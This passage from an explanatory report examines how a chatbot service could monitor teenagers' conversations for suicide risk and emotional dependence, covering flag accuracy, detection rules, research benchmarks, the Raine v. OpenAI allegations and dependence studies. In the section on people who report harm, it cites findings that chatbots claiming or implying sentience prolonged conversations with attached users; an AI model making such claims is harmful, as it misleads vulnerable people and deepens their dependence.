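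The counsellors agreed closely on which cases were low risk (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which were high risk (0.63). The model performed close to chance on moderate-risk cases. With plain instructions, it identified only 5% of high-risk cases. Adding examples to the instructions raised this to 48%, but also raised the share of other cases wrongly labelled high-risk from 7% to 30%. For one transcript, the model's output stated that the patient had confirmed a suicide plan, then that there were no explicit suicidal thoughts. A simple rule that a current plan implies suicidal thoughts would have corrected this.

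Other studies also suggest that models do best with clear cases. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally did well on the questions that clinicians had rated very low or very high risk. But chatbots can misjudge even extreme cases. In the veteran study by Lauderdale and colleagues, they underrated the most acute case.

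Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built written cases from the experiences of 180 adults. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were good at detecting the kind of risk, but had more trouble with suicidality than with partner violence or substance misuse. The researchers compared the models' severity ratings with the participants' own, not with a clinician's.

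The most recent of these tests, *K-Bench* (2026), is more encouraging. It uses clinician ratings and simulated conversations of 20 turns, and it supports the careful use of leading models to recognise concerns that need human review. Giving the models more time to reason didn't improve their handling of risk on average. This suggests that a fast model may be good enough for a monitor's first reading, though it would need testing on the service's own messages.

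### How many flags are real

Suppose that 1,500 of a service's million users make a true disclosure in a given week, in line with OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for ChatGPT. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag some of the 998,500 users who made no disclosure.

| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True disclosures flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
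| Users flagged wrongly | 9,985 | 999 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |
| Review time at five minutes a flag | 945 hours a week | 196 hours a week |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the positive predictive value is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or about 12%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises it to about 57% and reduces the number of full-time reviewers needed from roughly 24 to five. Raising sensitivity to 99% instead would find another 135 people but raise the predictive value only to 13%.

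A predictive value of 12% is useful for deciding which conversations a person should read, because about one flagged user in eight has made a disclosure, compared with one in 667 across the service. But 12% is far too low for automatically telling parents that their child has disclosed suicidal thoughts, because about seven of every eight such messages would be wrong.

These figures measure talk of suicide, not later suicidal acts. A flag counts as true if the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, even if they never act on them. The 1,500 doesn't include users who attempt suicide without writing about it. The 12% is also not comparable to the ASQ's similar 12.7% in the study of 15 emergency departments, which was the share of positive screens followed by an attempt within three months.

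Published accuracy figures can make a filter look better than it would be on a live service. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a filter from their company, Verily, which reads one message at a time. On 1,800 simulated messages, it had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. But the harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis. The false-positive rate rose to 14.1% on 794 human-written messages from a dataset about suicide and self-harm.

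A 14.1% false-positive rate across all million users would produce about 141,000 false flags a week and a predictive value of 1%. That estimate is too pessimistic because most users rarely write about anything resembling suicide. The true rate depends on how many do, so a service has to measure it on its own traffic. The service should also measure the rate per user, because false flags build up when someone sends many messages.

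A filter with a high predictive value can still miss many disclosures. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 2% of messages were crises, 72% of their filter's flags would be correct, compared with 90% for OpenAI's moderation filter. But OpenAI's filter caught only 42% of the crisis messages in the simulated set, partly because it wasn't built for all the types of crisis in the test.

Switching models can change the number of flags even when users haven't changed. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three models judged whether each of 3,000 items contained a crisis. The models agreed on 93% of the items, but Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. At those rates, a service that replaced GPT-5 with Claude would need about 50% more reviewers.

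A second reading can remove many of the false flags. Suppose another model reads the surrounding conversation for all 11,335 flagged users, clears 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers would then see about 2,280 conversations, of which 56% would be real disclosures. The second model would also discard about 68 real disclosures, but the service could still show those users a helpline number, since that doesn't require a reviewer.

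### A joke flagged and a goodbye missed

False flags caused by slang or fiction are easy to spot in review. The reviewer opens the conversation, finds a song lyric or a scene for drama class, and closes it with a note of the cause. After a few hundred such notes, the team will know which phrases and topics cause most of these false flags.

A classifier taught to ignore exaggeration and fiction can end up ignoring too much. In the Instagram study, males used exaggerated language about suicide more than expected, although the study included only 30 of them. A classifier that learns to dismiss such language may therefore dismiss more of what boys write, and boys are more likely than girls to die by suicide. Reviewers also shouldn't dismiss a role-play just because it is a story if a character has the same school, family and worries as the user.

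An indirect farewell is much harder to detect. Suppose a 17-year-old thanks the chatbot for all its help this year and asks how to find a good home for her cat. She may be leaving for university, or she may be planning suicide. Neither the thanks nor the question mentions death, so a classifier would probably give both a low risk score.

Models miss indirect signs in tests. In one dialogue from Byun and colleagues, a user announced a hundred days "clean". The clinicians took this as a sign of a past crisis, but all six models missed it. Newer models may be better at this. In a suicidal ideation scenario in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 8.6 out of 10 for crisis detection at the first turn. The older GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth or tenth turn, when the danger was completely explicit. Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages would reveal little about whether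 models miss indirect signs, because 91% of the crisis messages were explicit.

A farewell message that the service fails to flag never reaches the review queue. The service may find it only when a more explicit message leads a reviewer to read earlier ones, when a parent gets in touch, or when somebody checks a random sample of unflagged conversations. By then the message may look like an obvious warning, partly because the reviewer knows what happened next.

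A team that adjusts its threshold using only reviewers' decisions will therefore see nearly all of its false flags and hardly any of its misses. It will be tempted to keep raising the threshold, and its predictive value will probably improve as it misses more people. For an ambiguous message like the one about the cat, the chatbot can ask what is happening and whether the user is thinking about suicide. If she is leaving for university, answering takes her a few seconds.

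## Weighing repeated references over time

The question about the cat is more worrying if the girl who asked it had talked about wanting to die in three conversations the month before. Each of Callum's messages is mild, but 38 of them together may be cause for concern. A monitor that uses past messages needs rules for what to measure, how far back to look, and how much repetition or change is enough to bring in a reviewer.

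### Level, frequency, trend and change from baseline

| Measure | What it describes | One way to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How serious the user's references are | The highest or average score in the look-back window |
| Frequency | How often they come | Flagged messages per week, or per 100 messages |
| Trend | Whether they are becoming more serious or more frequent | The slope over the past six or eight weeks |
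| Change from baseline | Whether this week is unusual for this user | This week's count minus the user's usual count |

Level, frequency, trend and change from baseline can each suggest a different degree of risk. Callum's level is fairly low, since none of his messages scores above 0.55, but he sends about 3.5 of them a week. If they come at an even pace, he has no trend and no change from baseline. A teenager who mentions suicide once a month, each time with a plan, has a low frequency and a very high level.

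A falling trend can be falsely reassuring. In the first of Bryan and Rudd's two histories for Jim, his risk is high but falling when he dies, so a monitor that tracked only the trend would have recorded an improvement.

Frequency also depends on how much the user writes. If a girl goes from 100 messages a week to 300, and her flagged messages go from two to six, the count triples but the share stays at 2%. A monitor should keep both measures, because the share is better for detecting a change in what she talks about and the count is better for showing how much of her week she spends on the flagged topic.

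### How far back to look

A long look-back window catches slow patterns that a short one misses, but it also produces more false alarms, keeps sensitive records about a minor for longer, and lets a bad month affect how a later good month is assessed.

Designers can measure the window in time or in messages. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) uses a fixed number of a person's past posts to predict the risk level of later ones, and compares different numbers to balance accuracy against computing. Counting posts suits a forum where people post at a similar pace. A window in days is usually easier to interpret on a chatbot, where the last 30 messages might cover a month of Ruth's chemistry homework but only one evening of Callum's conversation.

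The same project tracks protective factors, such as support from family and friends, as well as risk factors. A monitor that stores only bad signs cannot record that Callum had a good fortnight.

A window with a hard edge behaves oddly. Under a thirty-day rule, a message counts in full on day 30 and not at all on day 31. The usual alternative is decay, in which each signal loses weight as it ages:

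weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of 14 days, today's message counts as 1, one from two weeks ago as 0.5, and one from eight weeks ago as about 0.06. If Callum keeps sending 3.5 messages a week, his weighted total settles at about 10. If he stops, the total halves every two weeks.

One half-life won't suit every signal. A monitor could use different periods for thoughts and behaviour, as the Columbia scale does. The periods below are judgements that nobody appears to have tested on chatbot logs.

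| Signal | How long it counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent, a plan or preparations | In full until a person has checked on the user | A change of subject doesn't mean the danger has passed |
| Suicidal thoughts with no plan | Half-life of about two weeks | Single episodes often pass, but several in a month matter |
| Remarks about being worn out or a burden | Half-life of about a month | Each means little, so the monitor needs to collect more of them |
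| A past attempt | No decay; stored with its date | It remains part of the user's chronic risk |

If a user names a day three weeks away, an ordinary decay rule would give that message its lowest weight just as the day arrives. The monitor should instead keep the message at full weight until well after the date. It also shouldn't treat the user as safe before that day, since people can act earlier than they planned.

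### False flags add up on long logs

The simplest way to use a chat history is to flag anyone with even one flagged message. This works tolerably on short logs but fails on long ones.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. The chance that a user with *n* harmless messages has at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance of a false alarm under a rule that requires three flags.

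| Harmless messages in the log | Chance of at least one false flag | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

If Callum has sent 4,000 messages in eleven weeks, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages would have a 98% chance of flagging him at least once, even if he had never said anything sad. To hold that chance to 1% over only 1,000 messages, the classifier would need a false-flag rate of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

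Vendors can make a false-flag rate look small by quoting it per message. If 0.1% of messages are falsely flagged, a teenager who sends 350 messages a week has about a 30% chance of at least one false flag each week.

On these assumptions, requiring three flags in 100 messages nearly eliminates the problem, but it misses anyone who, like Ruth, makes only one true disclosure.

The table also shows that the three-flag rule needs a window. Over a whole log of 1,000 messages, it wrongly flags 8% of users, and over 10,000 it wrongly flags nearly everyone. False flags can also accumulate under the rule that looks for ten messages above 0.4 in thirty days. A threshold that low might well wrongly flag 1% of messages, so someone sending 50 messages a day would collect about 15 false flags a month and exceed the limit with no real ones.

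So a monitor needs a second rule besides the one for single serious disclosures. This rule should count milder references only when several occur within a limited period, and it should adjust somewhat for how much the user writes.

### Errors come in clusters

False flags tend to come repeatedly from the same users, but the calculation above treats them as independent. A girl writing a novel in which a character dies may trigger the classifier forty times in a week, and a boy who uses a violent phrase about homework probably uses it every night.

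In an extreme case, the average rate is still 0.1%, but all the false flags come from 1% of users, for whom the classifier wrongly flags one message in ten. After 100 messages each, only about 1% of all users have a false flag, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent. But nearly all of that 1% have at least three, so the three-flag rule wrongly flags about 1% of users, more than 60 times the share in the table.

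A monitor that misses one disclosure from a teenager is also more likely to miss his next one. Qadir and colleagues' model missed 27% of personal disclosures when it read single messages. If its errors were independent, it would miss three in a row only 2% of the time. But many of the disclosures it missed looked like exaggeration, and a teenager who writes that way once will probably do it again. Repeated disclosures still make the monitor more likely to notice him, but by far less than if its errors were independent.

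Counting days or separate conversations instead of messages helps with the novel-writer, whose forty flags might fall on three evenings. If she writes every night, it doesn't help, but a reviewer can record that the flags came from a particular story, and the monitor can give that story less weight while still scoring everything else she writes in full. This is better than exempting her whole account, which would be easier but would also ignore any signs of risk in her other writing.

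### A cumulative-sum detector

A rule that only counts flags gives the same result whether twelve flags were spread evenly over a month or started last week. A cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s for industrial quality control, is a simple way to detect a sustained rise in flags.

Each week, the monitor adds the number of flagged messages to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. If it reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. In symbols:

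new total = max(0, old total + this week's flags − allowance)

Hana, an invented 15-year-old, usually has about 2.4 flagged messages a week. The service wants to detect a doubling to 4.8, so it sets the allowance halfway between the two rates, at 3.6, which is a common choice. The alarm threshold is 8.

| Week | Flagged messages | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
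| 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 8.2 (alarm) |
| 7 | 14 | 18.6 |
| 8 | 20 | 35.0 |

The allowance cancels out ordinary weeks, so they add nothing to the running total. Week 4 adds very little. Weeks 5 and 6 add more, and the alarm comes in the week when Hana has nine flagged messages, before her weekly count jumps to 14 and then 20.

A rule that requires ten flags in one week would raise an alarm a week later than the detector. A rule that requires five would raise it a week earlier, but it would also raise one for anyone who had six flags in one bad week and then returned to normal. That bad week would add 2.4 to the detector's total, and the next two quiet weeks would remove it.

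Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would also bring Hana's alarm forward to week 5, but it would trigger an alarm for any user with seven flags in a single week. Which threshold is better depends on how many reviewers the service has and what happens to a user after an alarm.

Twelve flags in one week are enough to trigger an alarm on their own, so one evening of dark role-play could set it off unless the monitor limits how many flags it counts per day. A week in which Hana doesn't open the app is missing data, so it should leave the total unchanged.

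### A steady high level raises no alarm

The detector measures change, so it misses a problem that was there from the start. Suppose another user has had 20 flagged messages every week since opening his account. If the service sets his allowance the same way as Hana's, at one and a half times his baseline of 20, it subtracts 30 each week. His total stays at zero, and after a year he has 1,040 flagged messages and no alarm. By contrast, Hana's total was 35 in her first week with 20 flagged messages.

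Callum has a milder version of the same problem. Even with Hana's allowance of 3.6, his references would never raise an alarm if they were evenly spaced.

A monitor can also miss a slow rise if its baseline keeps moving. Suppose it recalculates the baseline each week from the previous eight weeks and again sets the allowance at one and a half times that. A user whose flags increase by 5% a week stays about 24% above the recent average, so the monitor never issues an alert, even though her count doubles roughly every 14 weeks and is more than twelve times as high after a year.

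According to fluid vulnerability theory, a person with a high baseline risk may need a smaller trigger to enter a crisis, so repeated references to self-harm aren't necessarily safe just because they are normal for that user.

The remedy is a separate rule that uses fixed thresholds instead of the user's baseline. It could send a conversation to a reviewer when someone makes milder references on at least ten days in a thirty-day period, or when their average score over a month passes a set point. This would probably flag Callum if his references fall on enough different nights, and it would also cover new users, who have no baseline yet.

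A level rule will keep firing for people with long-standing suicidal thoughts. After a reviewer checks on such a user, the monitor might wait a month before repeating the level alarm, while the rules for change and for single disclosures stay on. Josie's clinicians take roughly this approach in March, with regular appointments and a plan for what to do if things get worse.

### Research on change in people's posts

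Counting flagged messages is a crude way to measure whether someone is getting worse. Several research groups have tried to detect the change from the text itself.

Much of this work comes from CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology that sets a shared task, in which teams build systems for the same data. In 2026, teams had to use sequences of social media posts to identify the writer's dominant state of mind in each post, find where it changed, and summarise how it developed.

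*LiFT* (2026), which studies how language models can learn to read sequences of posts, includes labelling instructions for posts from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Its definitions are useful for a monitor. A "switch" is a clear shift in mood, while an "escalation" keeps the same direction but grows in intensity, urgency or distress. A new topic doesn't count as a change, and stronger wording counts as escalation only if the severity has also increased. Under this rule, a monitor wouldn't raise an alarm just because a teenager had started swearing more.

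Under the same instructions, the first post in a sequence always gets the label for no change, since there is nothing to compare it with. A new user's first message would therefore get that label even if it stated a suicide plan.

Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, describe a system in which three language models vote on the state of mind in each post, and a separate classifier uses the results to find moments of change. The team ranked first on one of the two tasks about states of mind and fourth on moments of change. A monitor could work in the same order, with one model scoring messages as they arrive and a simpler program looking for change in the stored scores. This makes mistakes easier to trace than having one model assess three months of conversation at once.

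Summaries could help reviewers, who can't read all 4,000 of Callum's messages. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues' system produced better summaries when the examples in its prompt included the labels from the earlier stages. *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (2026) describes a different approach to finding patterns across people, which uses a small language model to label each sequence as improving, worsening, mixed or neutral, then counts the helpful and harmful states of mind in each post to find where the change occurs.

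However, the task measures whether systems agree with annotators about mood, not whether they can predict who will attempt suicide. Forum posts also differ from chatbot messages, which are shorter and more frequent and often answer a question the chatbot has just asked.

eRisk, a series of evaluations at the European conference CLEF, adds the question of timing. A system receives a person's posts in order and decides after each one whether to raise an alert or wait for more. The tasks have included self-harm as well as depression. One of the usual scores gives a correct alert a penalty for lateness:

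penalty = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o))

Here *k* is the number of posts the system has read and *o* is a deadline chosen by the organisers. With a deadline of 50 posts, an alert after 40 receives almost no penalty, and one after 60 is penalised almost as heavily as missing the person altogether. Penalising delay is a good idea, but this measure counts posts rather than hours, and Callum can send 50 messages in an evening while Ruth might take weeks.

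### How much an hour of context helps

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They looked for worrying words and grouped the messages around each one into segments, stopping at gaps of more than five minutes and limiting each segment to about 30 messages and an hour. They sorted the resulting 13,312 segments into six categories, ranging from no risk to a suicide attempt and encouragement of suicide.

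More than a third of the high-risk segments contained only indirect language, such as slang and euphemisms. A monitor that counts obvious keywords would have found none in those segments.

The researchers compared how the models performed when given the whole segment and when given only the worrying message. The prompts included labelled examples, and the scores are F1 averaged over the six categories.

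| Model | Whole segment | Message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 84.2 | 74.9 |

Wang and colleagues call context essential, which seems too strong for the models without extra training. Gemini and GPT-5 gained about three points from it, while GLM and Qwen did worse, in some cases only slightly. After training, Qwen scored more than nine points higher with context than without. More history may barely help a model, or even make it perform worse, until it has learned to use it.

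In another test, the researchers gave the models only the first 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each segment. The models could identify harmless conversations early, but usually identified suicide attempts only when given most of the segment. This supports rescoring a conversation as it continues, although part of the delay may come from how the researchers built the segments. They started from the worrying message and added messages on both sides, so the first 30% will often end before that message appears.

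The data contain more than nine segments per user on average, but the benchmark evaluates each segment separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model long-term history. Its results are evidence about the last hour, so evaluating a monitor that looks back three months requires a different kind of evidence.

### The flag record in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The most detailed public account of one teenager's self-harm flags over time comes from the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide that April after using ChatGPT for about seven months.

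Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The same figures appeared in the original complaint, which Hendrix (2025) summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

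If the figures are right, a simple rule would have been enough for a monitor. Flagging every message above 90% would have produced 23 flags. Hana's detector would have raised an alarm by the first week with 12 flags, though we can't tell which week that was from the alleged starting and final rates. A steady rise from 2.5 to 20 flags a week would account for only about 210 flags between December and April, so the rise was probably steeper at some point, or the final rate was well above 20.

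Ordinary false flags are unlikely to explain this pattern. The parents allege a peak of more than 650 messages a day, including the chatbot's own. At that volume, a false-flag rate of 0.1% would produce about five false flags a week. Clustered errors could produce more, but it would be strange for them to follow this pattern.

Adam's parents allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. His use of ChatGPT may therefore have grown about as fast as the number of flagged messages. A monitor that tracked only the share of flagged messages might have found little change, even as the number of worrying messages became very large.

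They also allege that the last image he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A classifier that scores each image alone can miss the risk even when months of earlier messages make the image's meaning clear. Giving the classifier those messages might have prevented the error.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court reply, reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company argued that Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it. According to the reply, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and he told it that people he had reached out to had ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to blame everyone else.

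OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. The company filed the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the legal question of cause. For a monitor, they are evidence of high chronic risk and make a later rise in flags more worrying, but they wouldn't explain why the weekly count rose so sharply over four months. The 100 referrals suggest that ChatGPT often detected that something was wrong, but a referral in the chat is the same response each time and may become less effective with repetition.

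The flag record remains an allegation because the case is still open. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case in the group. By 1 December there were 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Treating it as a service would shield OpenAI from product liability law.

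### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has since added a way for ChatGPT to carry warning signs from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern, such as suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.

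If the girl with the cat had mentioned a week earlier that she wanted to die, a summary could give ChatGPT a reason to ask her what was happening before it suggested an animal shelter.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, in which the danger became clearer over time.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses, one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
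| Improvement in safe responses, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. If the increase is relative, the starting rate was at most 67%, because a higher one would put the new rate above 100%. If the increase is 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. Either way, at least a third of the responses in those difficult tests were unsafe before the update.

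The company also doesn't report how often ChatGPT writes a summary for someone who was never in danger, how long it keeps summaries, or whether real users are safer. It gives no separate results for teenagers. With an average factuality score of 4.34, a few summaries could still contain serious errors. If a summary records a friend's suicide attempt as the user's own, ChatGPT may treat her as suicidal every time she asks for help with an essay, and she won't know why.

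Summaries alone are also not enough to monitor someone over time. A note that Callum has talked about feeling worn out would help ChatGPT respond to him tonight, but nobody could use it to tell whether he has got worse since September unless it also recorded how often he said so and on which dates.

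## Treating emotional dependence as a long-term signal

Callum's longer sessions and fewer mentions of his friends may mean that he is coming to depend on the chatbot. That would be a slow change, so it would belong with his chronic risk, though nobody has yet shown that it does. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk.

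To identify emotional dependence, OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Heavy use alone isn't dependence. For example, a girl who spends three hours a night writing a fantasy story with a chatbot, and sees her friends every weekend, uses it heavily but isn't obviously dependent on it.

### What a log can show

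Researchers mostly measure dependence with questionnaires. For example, they ask whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they can't use AI chatbots, an item quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026). A monitor has to look for signs of these feelings in the conversation log.

| Signal | How a service could measure it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Active minutes per day | Goes with self-reported dependence in adults |
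| Night use | Share of messages sent between midnight and 5 a.m. | A guess, though teenagers describe losing sleep |
| Saying the chatbot is the only confidant | A classifier | Partly tested: a broader dependence classifier roughly matches adults' survey answers |
| Withdrawal from people | Statements about dropping friends, or fewer mentions of them | A guess, though some teenagers describe it |
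| Distress at interruption | Messages after an outage, an update or the loss of a character | Questionnaires ask about it; the log version is a guess |

Nobody appears to have validated any of these signals on teenagers' logs. Frequent use is an especially weak one. McBain and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 64% of US teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily, so a rule based on daily use would flag about 44% of teenagers who had ever used one.

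The classifier evidence comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The team wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt for a language model to check a conversation for a particular sign, such as loneliness or possible dependence. Among about 400 surveyed users, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the main classifiers more often. This is reasonable evidence about groups, but the researchers present the results as descriptive statistics and don't claim high precision for individual conversations. Long conversations also produce more false positives, because a single triggering message marks the whole conversation.

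The questionnaires also have problems. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts a scale about dependence on other people for use with adolescents, and calls the validation preliminary. The scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* covers insecurity without AI, but also competitive pressure and worry about being replaced. A log-based measure that agreed perfectly with that scale might mostly identify students anxious about their careers.

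### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode for up to three months. Even among these heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most users' rates stayed flat or fell over time, while a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the rise.

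OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gave the same estimate for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company says some users show more than one kind of risk but doesn't say how many, so it is unclear how much these two groups overlap.

On a service with a million weekly users, 1,500 people would show emotional attachment and 1,500 would show signs of suicidal planning. If the two were unrelated, about two people would show both. If 50 people did, that would be more than 20 times the number expected by chance, and a strong reason to study attachment. Yet 97% of the attached users would still have shown no sign of suicidal planning that week.

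Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the second half of the project, a trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with one of two voices. The researchers assigned some of them personal or impersonal topics and let the rest choose their own. Those who spent more time per day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores.

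The researchers assigned the voice and topic at random, but not the time spent using the chatbot. Something else, such as a bad month at work, could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness might have come from the season. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was modest, at −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

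The trial's participants were also very different from the at-risk teenagers a monitor would look for. Their average age was 40, and they used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings about dependence in adults don't automatically apply to adolescents. Findings from such light users may also not apply to someone who chats for six hours a day.

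Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those given impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. A monitor that looks for dependence only in emotional conversations could therefore miss some of it.

### People who report harm

Attachment is very common among people who say a chatbot harmed them. In the logs of 19 such people, Moore and colleagues found that every user expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot and treated it as a person. When the chatbot claimed or implied it was sentient, the conversation went on over 50% longer than it otherwise would have. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews 36 cases from the media, in which intense or emotionally dependent use was also typical.

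Neither collection can show how dangerous attachment is, because the researchers started with people who had come to harm and can't say how many equally attached users are fine. Moore and colleagues also kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. They recommend using their labelling tool only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to check, since its labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

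### What teenagers say about it

Teenagers' own accounts give much more detail. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts all came from a forum about Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters.

| What the post described | Share of the 318 posts |
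|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to cut down | 18.9% |
| Feeling attached to the characters | 13.5% |
| Putting the chatbot before everything else | 12.6% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Distress over updates or lost features | 6.9% |
| Quitting and then going back | 4.7% |

One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. Others described skipping meals or classes. The percentages don't show how common these problems are among teenagers, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess". Even among these posts, only about one in thirteen described growing isolation, though others may have experienced it without mentioning it.

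A larger study from the same group, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), drew on 3,930 posts that a model had classified as likely to come from teenagers. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. A reminder that the companion is only software may therefore do little for a user who is already attached.

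These accounts are a good guide to what a monitor might look for, especially lost sleep and distress during outages, but they can't show how often such signs lead to anything worse.

### Which comes first

Lonely or depressed teenagers may seek out chatbots, so dependence could accompany poor mental health without causing it. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

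Researchers can partly separate whether distress leads to dependence or dependence leads to distress by surveying the same people more than once. They test whether distress in the first survey predicts dependence in the second, adjusting for initial dependence, then run the same test in reverse. In their review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) found one such study of adolescents, in China. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Wanting escape and company explained part of the link. Most of the other evidence in the review came from one-time surveys.

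One study is limited evidence, and similar research on the internet in general conflicts with it. Wang and Gong (2025), in *Exploring the dynamic interactions between internet addiction, anxiety, and loneliness in adolescents*, surveyed 1,720 Chinese secondary school students twice, five months apart. Internet addiction predicted later increases in both anxiety and loneliness. Chatbots may have different effects, or the chatbot study may have missed an effect. Neither study measured suicidal thoughts.

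Emotional dependence on a chatbot could help a monitor notice a distressed teenager who never mentions feeling low, even if the distress led to the dependence. Which one causes the other matters much more for the response, because cutting a teenager's chatbot use won't help if the use is only a symptom. It might also take away something that was helping.

### Isolation and feeling like a burden

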